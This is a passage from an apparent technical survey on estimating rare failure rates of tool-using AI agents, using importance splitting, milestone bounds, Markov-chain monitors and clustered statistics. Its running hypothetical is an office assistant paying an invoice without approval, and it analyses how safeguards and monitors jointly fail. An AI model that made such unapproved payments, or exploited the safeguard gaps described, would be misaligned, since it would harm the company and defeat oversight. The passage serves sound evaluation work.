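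When Planarian returns to an earlier point, it deliberately keeps the agent's memory of its failed attempts. This helps the agent finish a task, but it would invalidate a failure estimate, because an assistant that remembers paying the wrong invoice in another branch is no longer a copy of the original. The evaluator therefore also has to restore the conversation exactly.

Other systems already branch agents mid-run, mainly for training and for searching among possible solutions. *SPROUT* (2026) saves a coding agent's files and conversation after every turn. It forbids background processes, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) can start many copies from one saved state and return to an earlier state within milliseconds. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes tests that compare what an agent sees before and after restoration, but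 warns that passing them doesn't prove the states are identical when external services are involved.

The copies also need fresh randomness. At temperature 0 they would mostly repeat each other. If the saved state includes the random seed of a simulated manager, every copy might get the same reply to its approval request, and 50 copies would provide little more information than one.

### A useful score and a misleading one

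The evaluator decides which runs to copy by scoring how close each one is to failure. An ideal score would rank partial runs by their true probability of failing later, as *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) explains. That probability is unknown, so the evaluator has to use a substitute score.

One approach is to write a chain of increasingly strict conditions, as *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking* (2016) does for railway signaling. For the month-end failure, the chain might look like this, with made-up probabilities:

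| Level | Condition | Chance of reaching it from the previous level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task includes several invoices, one with a pending approval | 3% |
| 2 | The harness has summarized the conversation since the last register check | 10% |
| 3 | The summary omits the pending approval | 10% |
| 4 | The assistant pays that invoice while the approval is still pending | 20% |

The product is 6 in 100,000. With 1,000 partial runs per level, the idealized error is again 23%, and the runs cost at most $20,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 307,000 runs, or $1.5 million, to reach the same error.

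A score that seems reasonable for a rule about payments can reduce the number of dangerous runs. Suppose the evaluator scores runs by the number of invoices paid so far. At call 131, 100 of the 1,000 month-end runs have paid some invoices, checking the register before each one. The other 900, including the ten with the misleading summary, have paid none. Giving each group 500 places cuts the 900 runs to 500, so on average only five or six of the ten dangerous runs remain.

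| Grouping at call 131 | Expected failing runs | Relative error | Chance of an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary sampling) | 2 | 71% | 14% |
| By whether the summary omits the pending approval | 100 | 33% | under 1% |
| By number of payments so far | 1.1 | 100% | about 35% |

All three methods are unbiased, but using the misleading score is worse than using no score. A grader that looks for signs of wrongdoing could be similarly harmful, because a run heading for this failure looks normal until the payment.

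The score may also need to account for time. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that methods whose scores ignore time are ineffective when a failure depends on unlikely timing. An assistant with a misleading summary at call 100 has 100 calls left in which it could pay the invoice, but with the same summary at call 199 it has only one.

A score that works well for one kind of failure can miss another. The evaluator must count every unapproved payment as a failure, including those in runs that never produced a summary, but splitting doesn't make failures in those runs more common. If users' false claims of approval cause another 9 failures in 100,000 runs, the 1,000 initial runs will contain none of them 91% of the time. The estimate will then be about 6 in 100,000 when the true rate is 15. Splitting can't provide an upper limit that covers unknown kinds of failure, for the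 same reason that importance sampling can't.

*Analysis of the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting method* (2017), a study of molecular simulation, suggests comparing estimates from several scores, since the estimates should agree on average. As with importance sampling, agreement proves little, because all the scores might fail to detect false claims.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars often use a related method called adaptive stress testing. A reinforcement-learning program controls the random events in a simulator, such as sensor errors or the movements of other aircraft. It gets a higher reward for causing a failure through probable events than through unlikely ones, so it learns to find the most likely path to a failure.

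*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. The search found several categories of near mid-air collisions, and the results contributed to the system's certification case. When the search had no access to the simulator's internal state, it controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driving, where deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree search, and did so more efficiently.

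*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding a failure, finding the most likely one and estimating the probability of any failure. The probability of any failure can be much higher than that of the most likely one. If the assistant's most likely failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 others have a probability of 1 in a million each, the total failure rate is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the probability of the most likely failure. A search that keeps returning to the same failure would not reveal this difference. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes convergence to a single failure as a common drawback of failure searches.

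Research on tool-using language-model agents has mostly focused on finding failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) diagnoses why an agent failed, uses the explanation to write new executable tests, and groups the resulting failures by cause. *CART* (2026) adapts its attacks based on what has worked so far, and its test cases include agents. It usually finds more failures than replaying fixed prompts, but according to the paper, the share of tests devoted to a kind of failure doesn't indicate how common it is in the real world.

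No one seems to have published a splitting estimate of a tool-using agent's failure rate. The necessary parts exist separately: systems that branch agents mid-run, splitting algorithms tested on short texts, and programs that search for agent failures. An evaluator could combine them by first searching for runs with unapproved payments, then using the situations those runs passed through as levels for splitting. Failures would be overrepresented in the search runs, so the evaluator would then need to estimate the rate from fresh runs on tasks drawn from the January log.

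## Building a bound for a long task from tests of its parts

Splitting can copy only states that some run has already reached. An evaluator can also write intermediate states by hand, test the agent from each one, and calculate a result for the whole task from those tests. Each test is shorter and cheaper than a complete run, and an agent that never completes the whole task in testing may still complete some of its parts. But the calculated result depends on assumptions about how the parts fit together, which separate tests of the parts cannot check.

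### Estimating success from milestones

Phuong and colleagues (2024) used this approach to estimate how likely language models were to complete dangerous tasks. They divided each task into milestones that the agent had to reach in order, and tested the agent on each milestone from a state in which the earlier ones were already complete. As in splitting, the product of the success rates at the milestones estimates the chance of completing the whole task, even when that chance is too small to observe in complete runs. Unlike in splitting, the starting states came from a solution written by a person.

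*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each task, it compared the success rate over 100 complete runs with an estimate from 100 tests per milestone. When success required passing every milestone in order, the measured rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low.

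The estimates were too low because an agent can reach the right answer while skipping milestones or taking them in a different order. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose sequential tasks, which favor the method. They expect larger errors on tasks such as debugging a large codebase, where an agent can sensibly start in several places. An estimate that is too low is merely pessimistic when the task is useful, but it gives false reassurance when the task is dangerous.

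Phuong and colleagues used another method for tasks that the agent could not solve even with milestones. At each step, an expert checked several sampled actions, from most to least probable, and picked the first that seemed to make progress. If this was the $i$th action, they multiplied the estimated success rate by $1/(i(i+1))$. This factor is only 1/2 even when the expert picks the most probable action, so ten such steps reduce the estimate to 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates correlated little with actual success rates and were always too low.

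Milestones also help interpret complete runs, because they show whether an agent handled a situation well or never reached it. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a test of whether security agents could reuse information found earlier in a task. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this because it usually failed to reach the point where it needed the information. An agent can also look safe because it rarely reaches the situations where it could fail. If only 12 of the office assistant's 300 clean runs reach a decision about an unapproved invoice, the exact binomial upper limit on the failure rate is 1% per run but 22% per decision.

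### What a clean sheet implies about a campaign

Tests from milestones concern single attempts, whereas a supplier who wants an unapproved invoice paid can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate what a "clean sheet", a record with no successes at any milestone, implies about such a campaign. In this setting a success is a step toward harm, and a failure is what the company wants. Suppose the supplier needs the assistant to pass four milestones:

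1. Accept the invoice as genuine.
2. Enter an approval in the register that the manager never gave.
3. Put the invoice on the payment list.
4. Pay it.

An attempt is one try at one milestone. A success moves the campaign to the next milestone, and a failure sends it back to the last checkpoint, the point up to which progress survives a failure. If the company restores the register and the payment list after every failure, the supplier starts again from milestone 1. If the false approval stays in the register, the supplier can resume at milestone 3. If the company's systems keep all progress, the supplier loses only the failed attempt.

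The campaign's chance of success depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. Suppose it has four milestones, each attempt at a milestone has a 1% chance of success, and the supplier makes 100 attempts. If a failure erases all progress, the campaign needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in a million. If failures erase nothing, it needs any four successes, which has a probability of 1.8%.

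To get a bound that holds for any milestone probabilities, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues count the ways in which a campaign can end in success. If each failure erases everything, the supplier needs four successes in a row. With $B$ attempts, this streak can end at attempt 4, 5, and so on up to $B$, which makes $B-3$ possible windows. Each window has a probability of at most $p_1p_2p_3p_4$, so the total is at most $(B-3)\,p_1p_2p_3p_4$. If the supplier keeps all progress, the four successes can fall on any four of the $B$ attempts. In general, when checkpoints divide $k$ milestones into $a$ segments,

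$$P(\text{campaign succeeds})\le\binom{B-k+a}{a}\,p_1p_2\cdots p_k.$$

The researchers applied their analysis to a published record. Two early Gemini models had each failed all ten tests at each of four milestones in a task of Phuong and colleagues. The argument for a 97.5% confidence level goes as follows:

1. If the milestone probabilities are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the chance of 40 failures is $\left[(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)\right]^{10}$.
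2. Rule out all sets of probabilities that make this chance smaller than 2.5%, or 1 in 40.
3. Among the remaining sets, the product $p_1p_2p_3p_4$ is largest when all four are equal. Solving $(1-p)^{40}=1/40$ gives $p$ = 8.8%, so the product is about 6 in 100,000.
4. Multiply by the number of windows, $B-3$. The result stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

| What a failure erases | Most attempts for which the risk is certified to be at most 1% |
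|---|---|
| All progress, by counting windows | 169 |
| All progress, with a computer search | 185 |
| Only the failed attempt | 10 |

The search does slightly better because the window count includes too many possible starting points for a streak. A new streak can start only after the previous one has broken, and a broken streak sometimes uses up more than one attempt. The computer checked that the risk stays below 1% for every set of probabilities that step 2 does not rule out. At 186 attempts, the risk already exceeds that limit when the four probabilities are equal.

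Confusing the two reset rules would be a serious error. With success probabilities of 8.8%, a supplier who keeps all progress and makes 169 attempts succeeds more than 99.9% of the time.

An evaluator can also choose the number of tests to suit the planned claim. To show with 95% confidence that a campaign of 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of success, the window bound requires:

| What a failure erases | Clean tests per milestone | Total |
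|---|---|---|
| All progress | 13 | 52 |
| Progress since the false approval | 63 | 252 |
| Only the failed attempt | 1,069 | 4,276 |

Even at $5 per partial run, testing costs from $260 to about $21,000, so better resets may be cheaper. If the company clears unconfirmed approvals from the register every night, the supplier loses a checkpoint and the evaluator can make a stronger claim from the same tests.

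The evaluator has to fix the number of tests in advance, and this certificate is available only if every test fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also work out how to allocate the tests. When the campaign is long and its overall risk is small, the most efficient plan divides almost all tests equally among milestones in segments that the campaign probably cannot complete. It assigns almost none to segments that the campaign will nearly always complete, because a good result there would barely change the risk.

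### The assumption behind the certificate

The bound holds even if an attacker adapts and the agent remembers earlier attempts, but only under three conditions. First, there must be no route around the milestones and no reset that leaves more progress than the rules allow. Second, every attempt must count toward the budget. Third, the chance of passing a milestone in deployment must never exceed the chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this third condition the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it.

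These conditions could fail for the office assistant. It might pay the invoice without entering any approval, which skips a milestone. The evaluator's prepared state for milestone 3 might contain a short, tidy conversation, while the real assistant reaches that milestone after 150 calls with a misleading summary. Or the supplier might learn from each refusal which excuse works best.

A cap on the average success rate is not enough. The counterexample is the hidden condition described earlier, which determines at the start of a campaign whether every attempt will succeed. For the assistant, it could be a saved note that this supplier never needs approval. Suppose the note is present in 8.8% of campaigns. An evaluator who starts each test afresh sees an 8.8% success rate at every milestone, as if the attempts were independent, and forty clean tests are equally likely in both cases. But a campaign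 of four attempts succeeds 8.8% of the time, which is about 1,460 times the product of the four probabilities. The third condition fails because, after one success, the next attempt is certain to succeed.

The evaluator can look for such a cause by continuing some tests after the agent passes a milestone. If agents that have passed milestone 1 then pass milestone 2 far more often than agents started from a prepared state, the prepared state is missing something. This check can't be done if no test succeeds.

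### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

Milestones require the evaluator to choose one route through the task in advance. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, instead learn the possible routes from recorded runs. They build a Markov chain, a model with a list of states and a fixed probability of moving from each state to each of the others:

1. Choose a few yes-or-no conditions that matter for the rule. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
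2. Translate every recorded run into a sequence of these states.
3. Count how often each state follows each other state, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Calculate, for every state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe one.

In an example with a household robot, the conditions include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. The stove came on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that started with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, a probability of about 17%.

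Step 4 uses the fact that the risk in a state is the average of the risks in the states that can follow. If $h(s)$ is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from $s$, then

$$h(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s)\,h(s'),$$

where $h$ is 1 for unsafe states and 0 once the task has ended safely. Suppose recorded runs of the assistant give these probabilities per tool call:

| Current state | No change | Misleading summary appears | Unapproved payment | Task ends safely |
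|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval pending, no misleading summary | 90% | 1% | 0% | 9% |
| Approval pending, misleading summary | 80% | n/a | 4% | 16% |

Once a misleading summary exists, the task is four times as likely to end safely as to end in payment, so the risk of payment is 20%. If there is no misleading summary yet, the chance that one appears before the task ends is 10%, so the risk is 10% × 20% = 2%. The chain can combine evidence from different runs. For example, one group of runs can be used to estimate how often misleading summaries appear, and another to estimate how the assistant behaves after one.

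Wang and colleagues use the chain as a monitor during operation. When the calculated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Monitor, with a threshold of 90% | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
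| Adds a warning | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stops the agent | 2.6% | 10.4% |

Stopping the agent prevented most unsafe behavior, mainly because the agent then did little of anything, safe or unsafe. The warning was a better compromise, but one run in seven was still unsafe.

They also tested the monitor on a self-driving system that does not use a language model. The monitor warned before every violation. With a threshold of 70%, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. With a threshold of 30%, it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning came 15.8 seconds ahead.

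### How much the learned chain can guarantee

Wang and colleagues give an error bound for the calculated probability. If $p$ is the true probability of staying safe and $\hat p$ is the one from the learned chain, then with enough runs

$$P\left(|\hat p-p|\le\varepsilon\right)\ge1-\delta.$$

How many visits each state needs depends on how strongly small errors in single transitions affect the final result. That number grows with the square of a factor that was between 1 and 481 for the household chains, but between 10 million and 100 million for driving. Cars stay in the same state for long periods, so tiny errors in the rare transitions have large effects. An agent that makes 200 calls and very rarely does anything dangerous might have the same problem.

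The household chains needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The driving chains needed 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task or scenario to test whether the monitor gives useful warnings with little data, so their experiments do not certify any failure probability.

Okamoto's formula also requires 185 runs, the smallest of these numbers, to estimate one probability to within 10 percentage points by counting failures in complete runs. Learning a chain therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs needed to guarantee an overall failure rate, but it does give a separate risk for every state, which a monitor needs. An error of 10 percentage points is far too large for the assistant's target of 1 in 1,000.

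Rare transitions are also hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues normally add one imaginary observation to each possible transition, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose a dangerous state has four possible next states, one of which is an unapproved payment, and the assistant passes through it 30 times without making one. The estimated probability of an unapproved payment is then 1/(30 + 4), or 2.9%, instead of zero. Neither estimate helps much in judging whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

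The error bound also assumes that the real process is a Markov chain over the chosen states, so the next step must depend only on the current state. A language model's next step can depend on anything in the conversation, and an evaluator can easily leave something that matters out of the states. Suppose the assistant checks the register twice before paying, and makes an unapproved payment only if it misreads the register both times. In 10% of runs, a misleading summary makes it misread both checks, and in the rest it reads both correctly. If the states don't record the summary, the chain has a 10% error rate at each check, so the calculated risk of an unapproved payment is 1%, when the true risk is 10%.

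Missing history can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the assistant handles 30 invoices per run. In a tenth of runs, a misleading summary gives each payment a 20% chance of being improper, and in the other runs no payments are improper. Averaged over all runs, 2% of payments are improper. A chain that omits the summary treats improper payments as independent and calculates a 45% chance of at least one per run, although the true figure is 10%. Recording more runs would not correct either estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover such omissions.

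An evaluator can test whether a state leaves out relevant history by splitting the visits to it according to what happened before. If the assistant pays in 20% of visits that follow a summary and in none of the others, the state should record whether a summary came before. But each added yes-or-no condition can double the number of states, so ten conditions can split one state into 1,024, leaving fewer observations for each.

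### Combining the error rates of safeguards

The same problem arises when an evaluator measures how often separate safeguards fail and combines the rates. Suppose the assistant requests an unapproved payment. The harness lets through 1% of such requests, and a second language model that reviews payments misses 2%. The company loses money only if both safeguards fail.

| How the failures are related | Chance that both fail |
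|---|---|
| They are independent | 1 in 5,000 |
| An outdated register entry fools both in 0.5% of cases, and they are otherwise independent | About 1 in 200 |
| The reviewer misses everything that the harness misses | 1 in 100 |

Without any information about dependence, two failure rates $p$ and $q$ allow only the conclusion that

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1)\le P(\text{both fail})\le\min(p,q).$$

So in the worst case the reviewer adds nothing. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* gives a simpler example, in which an agent runs a redaction tool with failure rate $p$ twice on the same file. The tool will overlook the same names both times, so the true failure rate is still $p$, not the $p^2$ obtained by multiplying the two rates.

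Dependence matters much less when any single failure is enough to cause harm. If two components fail independently at rates of 1% and 2%, the probability that at least one fails is 2.98%. That probability cannot exceed 3% even if the failures are dependent, so adding the rates gives a safe bound, which is nearly exact when the failures are independent.

Real tasks mix these two situations. In the paper's main example, an agent redacts one file, merges it with a second and emails the result to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time. The email leaks data if the second file is sensitive, or if the first is sensitive and redaction fails. If these three events are independent, the probability of a leak is 27.2%. In the worst case, redaction fails only when the first file is sensitive and the second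 is not, and the probability is 30%.

The method finds the worst case for any sequence of recorded actions by searching over every pattern of dependence that fits the measured rates. An exact search has to consider all combinations of facts, and 200 yes-or-no facts have about $10^{60}$ combinations. The researchers therefore use an approximation that tracks only pairs of facts, which can overstate the worst case but never understate it. An evaluator who knows that two failures are independent, or tend to occur together, can add this knowledge to narrow the bound.

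The method checks one recorded sequence of actions while the agent is working. To make a claim about future runs, the evaluator also needs to know how often each kind of sequence occurs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes organizing such claims by dividing an agent's safety checks into three layers, according to when the necessary information becomes available. For a care robot, one layer checks the plan against the user's wishes and the rules, another checks whether conditions in the building allow it, and the third controls the robot's movements.

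Each layer has a contract. If its assumption holds, it provides its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee is the assumption of the next layer. If $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$ are the guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives

$$P(\text{all hold})=P(G_1)\,P(G_2\mid G_1)\,P(G_3\mid G_1,G_2).$$

Multiplying the layers' probabilities gives the exact probability that all three guarantees hold, whether or not the layers are independent, provided that the evaluator measures each layer in situations where the earlier guarantees held. If the evaluator knows only the separate probabilities $P(G_i)$, all three guarantees hold with probability at least $P(G_1)+P(G_2)+P(G_3)-2$. With 99% for each layer, this lower bound is 97%, just below the 97.03% for independent layers.

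This position paper only sketches the architecture. Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment needs at least three layers, but a purely digital agent such as the office assistant has no movements to control, so the last layer would have to be redefined for it. They also leave open how to estimate the probabilities from runs that are not independent and how to keep the contracts valid when conditions change.

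The chain rule can save the company a lot of testing. An unapproved payment requires the assistant to make an improper request and the harness to then fail to block it. Suppose the assistant makes no improper request in 368 complete runs, and the harness blocks all 368 improper requests in a separate test. Each result gives 97.5% confidence that the failure rate of the part tested is at most 1%. With at least 95% confidence, both limits hold and the rate of unapproved payments is at most 1 in 10,000. Establishing the same limit from complete runs alone would take 29,956 runs with no unapproved payments.

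But the harness has to be tested on improper requests like those the assistant itself would make, because the second probability in the product is its failure rate on those requests. If the tester's requests are all crude and the assistant's are subtle, the limit doesn't apply. Testing the reviewer separately would not improve the guarantee unless the evaluator can limit how often the reviewer and the harness fail together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a general result by Bishop and Povyakalo. If a system fails only when all its components fail, and those failures can depend on each other in any way, testing the components has no advantage over testing the whole system.

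### Whether short tasks predict long ones

The simplest model of a long task assumes that an agent fails at each step with the same probability $\epsilon$, independently of the other steps. The agent then completes $T$ steps with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. Under this model, an agent that succeeds at 90% of short tasks should succeed at $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of tasks four times as long.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) provides data to test this. Khanal, Tao and Zhou gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from at most five minutes ("short") to at least two hours ("very long"). The average success rate fell from 76.3% for short tasks to 50.5% for long ones, then rose to 52.1% for very long ones.

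They conclude that reliability falls faster than the formula predicts, and give two models as examples. But when their rule that long tasks have about four times as many steps is applied to all ten models, eight do better than predicted. Some of the results are:

| Model | Short tasks, measured | Long tasks, predicted | Long tasks, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
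| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 81.1% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |

The measured rates have margins of error of about 7 to 9 percentage points, so the small difference for GLM-4.5 Air could be chance, but the differences for the other three models are unlikely to be. The formula is far too pessimistic for Mistral Small and too optimistic for Qwen3 30B, so an evaluator can't rely on it to err in one direction.

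Some results are better than predicted because tasks differ in difficulty, which also distorts predictions for repeated attempts. If an agent always solves half of all short tasks and always fails the other half, the formula predicts that it will solve 6% of long tasks made of four such parts. But if each long task contains only parts the agent can solve or only parts it can't, the agent still solves half of the long tasks.

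Khanal and colleagues attribute the worse-than-predicted results to clustered errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But under the formula they are testing, clustering would make results better than predicted. If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, both succeed in 81% of runs when they are independent, but in 90% when they always succeed or fail together. Clustering can hurt when an agent would otherwise recover from its mistakes, but the formula does not allow for recovery.

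A more likely explanation is that the steps in long tasks are harder. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of short tasks and 25% of very long ones. A difference that appears so early can't come mainly from errors that build up over many subtasks.

Human working time is also a poor measure of length for an agent. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same duration need 15 to 25. From short to very long tasks, the average share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance, fell from 90% to 44% in software engineering but only from 74% to 71% in document processing. The experiment measured failures to finish a task, not violations of a rule such as the assistant's payment rule, which might depend on length quite differently.

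The evaluator could divide the assistant's 200 calls into 20 stretches of ten and test each stretch separately. A run is clean only if all 20 stretches are clean, so $n$ clean tests of every stretch are as probable as $n$ clean complete runs. Showing that at most 1 in 1,000 runs fail therefore takes 2,995 tests of each stretch, or 599,000 tool calls, the same number as 2,995 complete runs. Testing in parts saves work when harm requires several unlikely steps, as in the supplier's campaign, but not when a single mistake anywhere in the run is enough. The evaluator would also have to start each stretch from states that the assistant reaches on its own, which happens automatically in complete runs.

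## When runs are dependent, tests are chosen along the way or graders err

Complete runs avoid artificial starting states, but the failure limit calculated from them can still be too low. Suppose the company tests the office assistant on 100 tasks from the January log, 30 times each, and sees no unapproved payment. For 3,000 clean runs, the exact binomial method gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. That limit could be too low by a factor of 30, because the method requires independent runs and the company has only 100 independent tasks.

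### Repeated runs of the same task

If the assistant handles a task correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the second run adds less information than a run of a new task. The within-task correlation $\rho$ measures this. If task $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then

$$\rho=\frac{\text{variance of }p_i\text{ between tasks}}{\text{variance of }p_i\text{ between tasks}+\text{average of }p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

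It is 0 if all tasks have the same failure probability and 1 if each task fails either always or never. For $N$ tasks with $R$ runs each, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{NR}{1+(R-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to 3,000/15.5, or about 194, independent runs. Most of the repeats add little, since four runs per task would already be equivalent to 160 independent runs, and no number of repeats would raise that above 200.

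Correlations this high are common. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems. For agents that search the web and use other tools, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on the question-answering benchmark GAIA.

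These numbers describe success at a task, and rule violations may cluster quite differently. The assistant's own record can't settle the matter. With no failures, the estimated variance is zero both between and within tasks, so the formula for $\rho$ gives 0/0. The same clean record then supports very different limits:

| Assumption about the tasks | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All have the same failure probability ($\rho$ = 0) | 0.1% |
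| The correlation is 0.5 | about 1.5% |
| Each fails always or never ($\rho$ = 1) | 2.95% |

If 3% of all tasks failed on every run, a random sample of 100 would still miss them all 4.8% of the time. The limit of 2.95% holds however correlated a task's runs are. If a task counts as failing when any of its 30 runs fails, the evaluator has 100 independent observations without a failure, and the failure rate per run can't exceed the share of failing tasks.

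The limit of 0.1% is still correct for the assistant's average failure rate on those 100 tasks, but the company wants to know about next month's tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that each needs its own interval. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the interval from pooling all runs was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

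The simplest remedy is to run 3,000 different tasks once each, which supports the limit of 0.1% at any correlation. When each new task costs money to prepare, some repetition makes sense. Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per task that makes the estimate most precise for a given budget:

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\text{within-task variance}}{\text{between-task variance}}\times\frac{\text{cost of a new task}}{\text{cost of a run}}}.$$

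If preparing a mailbox and ledger costs $50, a run costs $5 and the correlation is 0.5, the best number is about three.

### Error bars for clustered runs

Once some runs have failed, the evaluator can measure how much the failures cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which adds a term for pairs of results from the same cluster:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\ne j}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

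Here $n$ is the total number of results, $s_{i,c}$ is result $i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 runs fail. The ordinary standard error is 0.18 percentage points. The clustered standard error is about the same, 0.15 points, if the failures come from 30 different tasks, but it rises to 1.0 point if they all come from one task. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

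The clustered formula needs many clusters and a fair number of failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that normal intervals were too narrow even with this formula. Only a Bayesian model that allowed tasks to differ in difficulty reached the stated confidence level. For independent questions, they recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals. However, their main simulations drew true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%, so few had failure rates near zero. When an agent has few or no failures, treating each task as one observation and applying the exact binomial method is safer.

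Tasks can also depend on each other. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of simulations. Clustering by repository reduced this to 3.5%. For the office assistant, it might be right to cluster tasks by supplier or by the employee making the request.

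### Choices made during testing

An evaluator who keeps testing until the latest 2,995 runs are all clean will eventually pass any assistant that sometimes succeeds. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, such a streak takes about 19,000 runs on average. Less obvious forms of early stopping also make results less reliable. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 evaluations and recomputed a normal 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the evaluations.

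Evaluators also decide which runs count. In *ClawsBench* (2026), Li, Choe and colleagues tested office agents on simulated mail, calendar, document and chat services, and lost 36 of 7,260 runs to infrastructure failures. That is about 0.5%, or about five times the assistant's target of 0.1%. If the company loses 15 of its 3,000 runs and all of them would have ended in unapproved payments, the upper limit rises to 0.77%, even if every run was independent.

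Lost runs may well be riskier than average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined public collections of failed runs and found that in one set, from hand-built agent systems, 45% ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A filter that reacts to hostile emails would remove the runs in which the assistant faces an attack. The evaluator should therefore define what counts as an invalid run before testing, and report the limit both without the lost runs and with all of them counted as failures.

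Repairing the assistant and retesting it on the same tasks can understate its failure rate. Suppose it always fails on 5% of tasks, for many unrelated reasons. The evaluator finds five bad tasks among 100 and adds an instruction for each. The assistant now passes all 100, which seems to support the limit of 2.95%, but its failure rate on new tasks is still close to 5%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), Zhang, Wang and Lei studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. When they reviewed fresh conversations after a round of fixes, they found 14 more failure patterns, several of them earlier defects that had returned.

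The same caution applies to choosing among versions. Suppose the evaluator tests ten versions of the instructions with 1,000 independent runs each, and all ten have a true failure rate just above 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If the evaluator reports only that version, with a "95% limit" of 0.3%, the limit will be wrong far more than 5% of the time. The evaluator can retest the chosen version on new tasks, or divide the 5% error among all ten versions, which raises the requirement to about 1,760 runs without a failure for each. The software package *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every comparison the evaluator ran, including those left out of the report.

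### Checking continuously without losing validity

An e-process lets the evaluator check the results after every run and stop at any time. It is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis, here that the assistant fails in at least 1 of 1,000 runs. The score is like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the failure rate is lower, at odds that would be fair if it were exactly 1 in 1,000.

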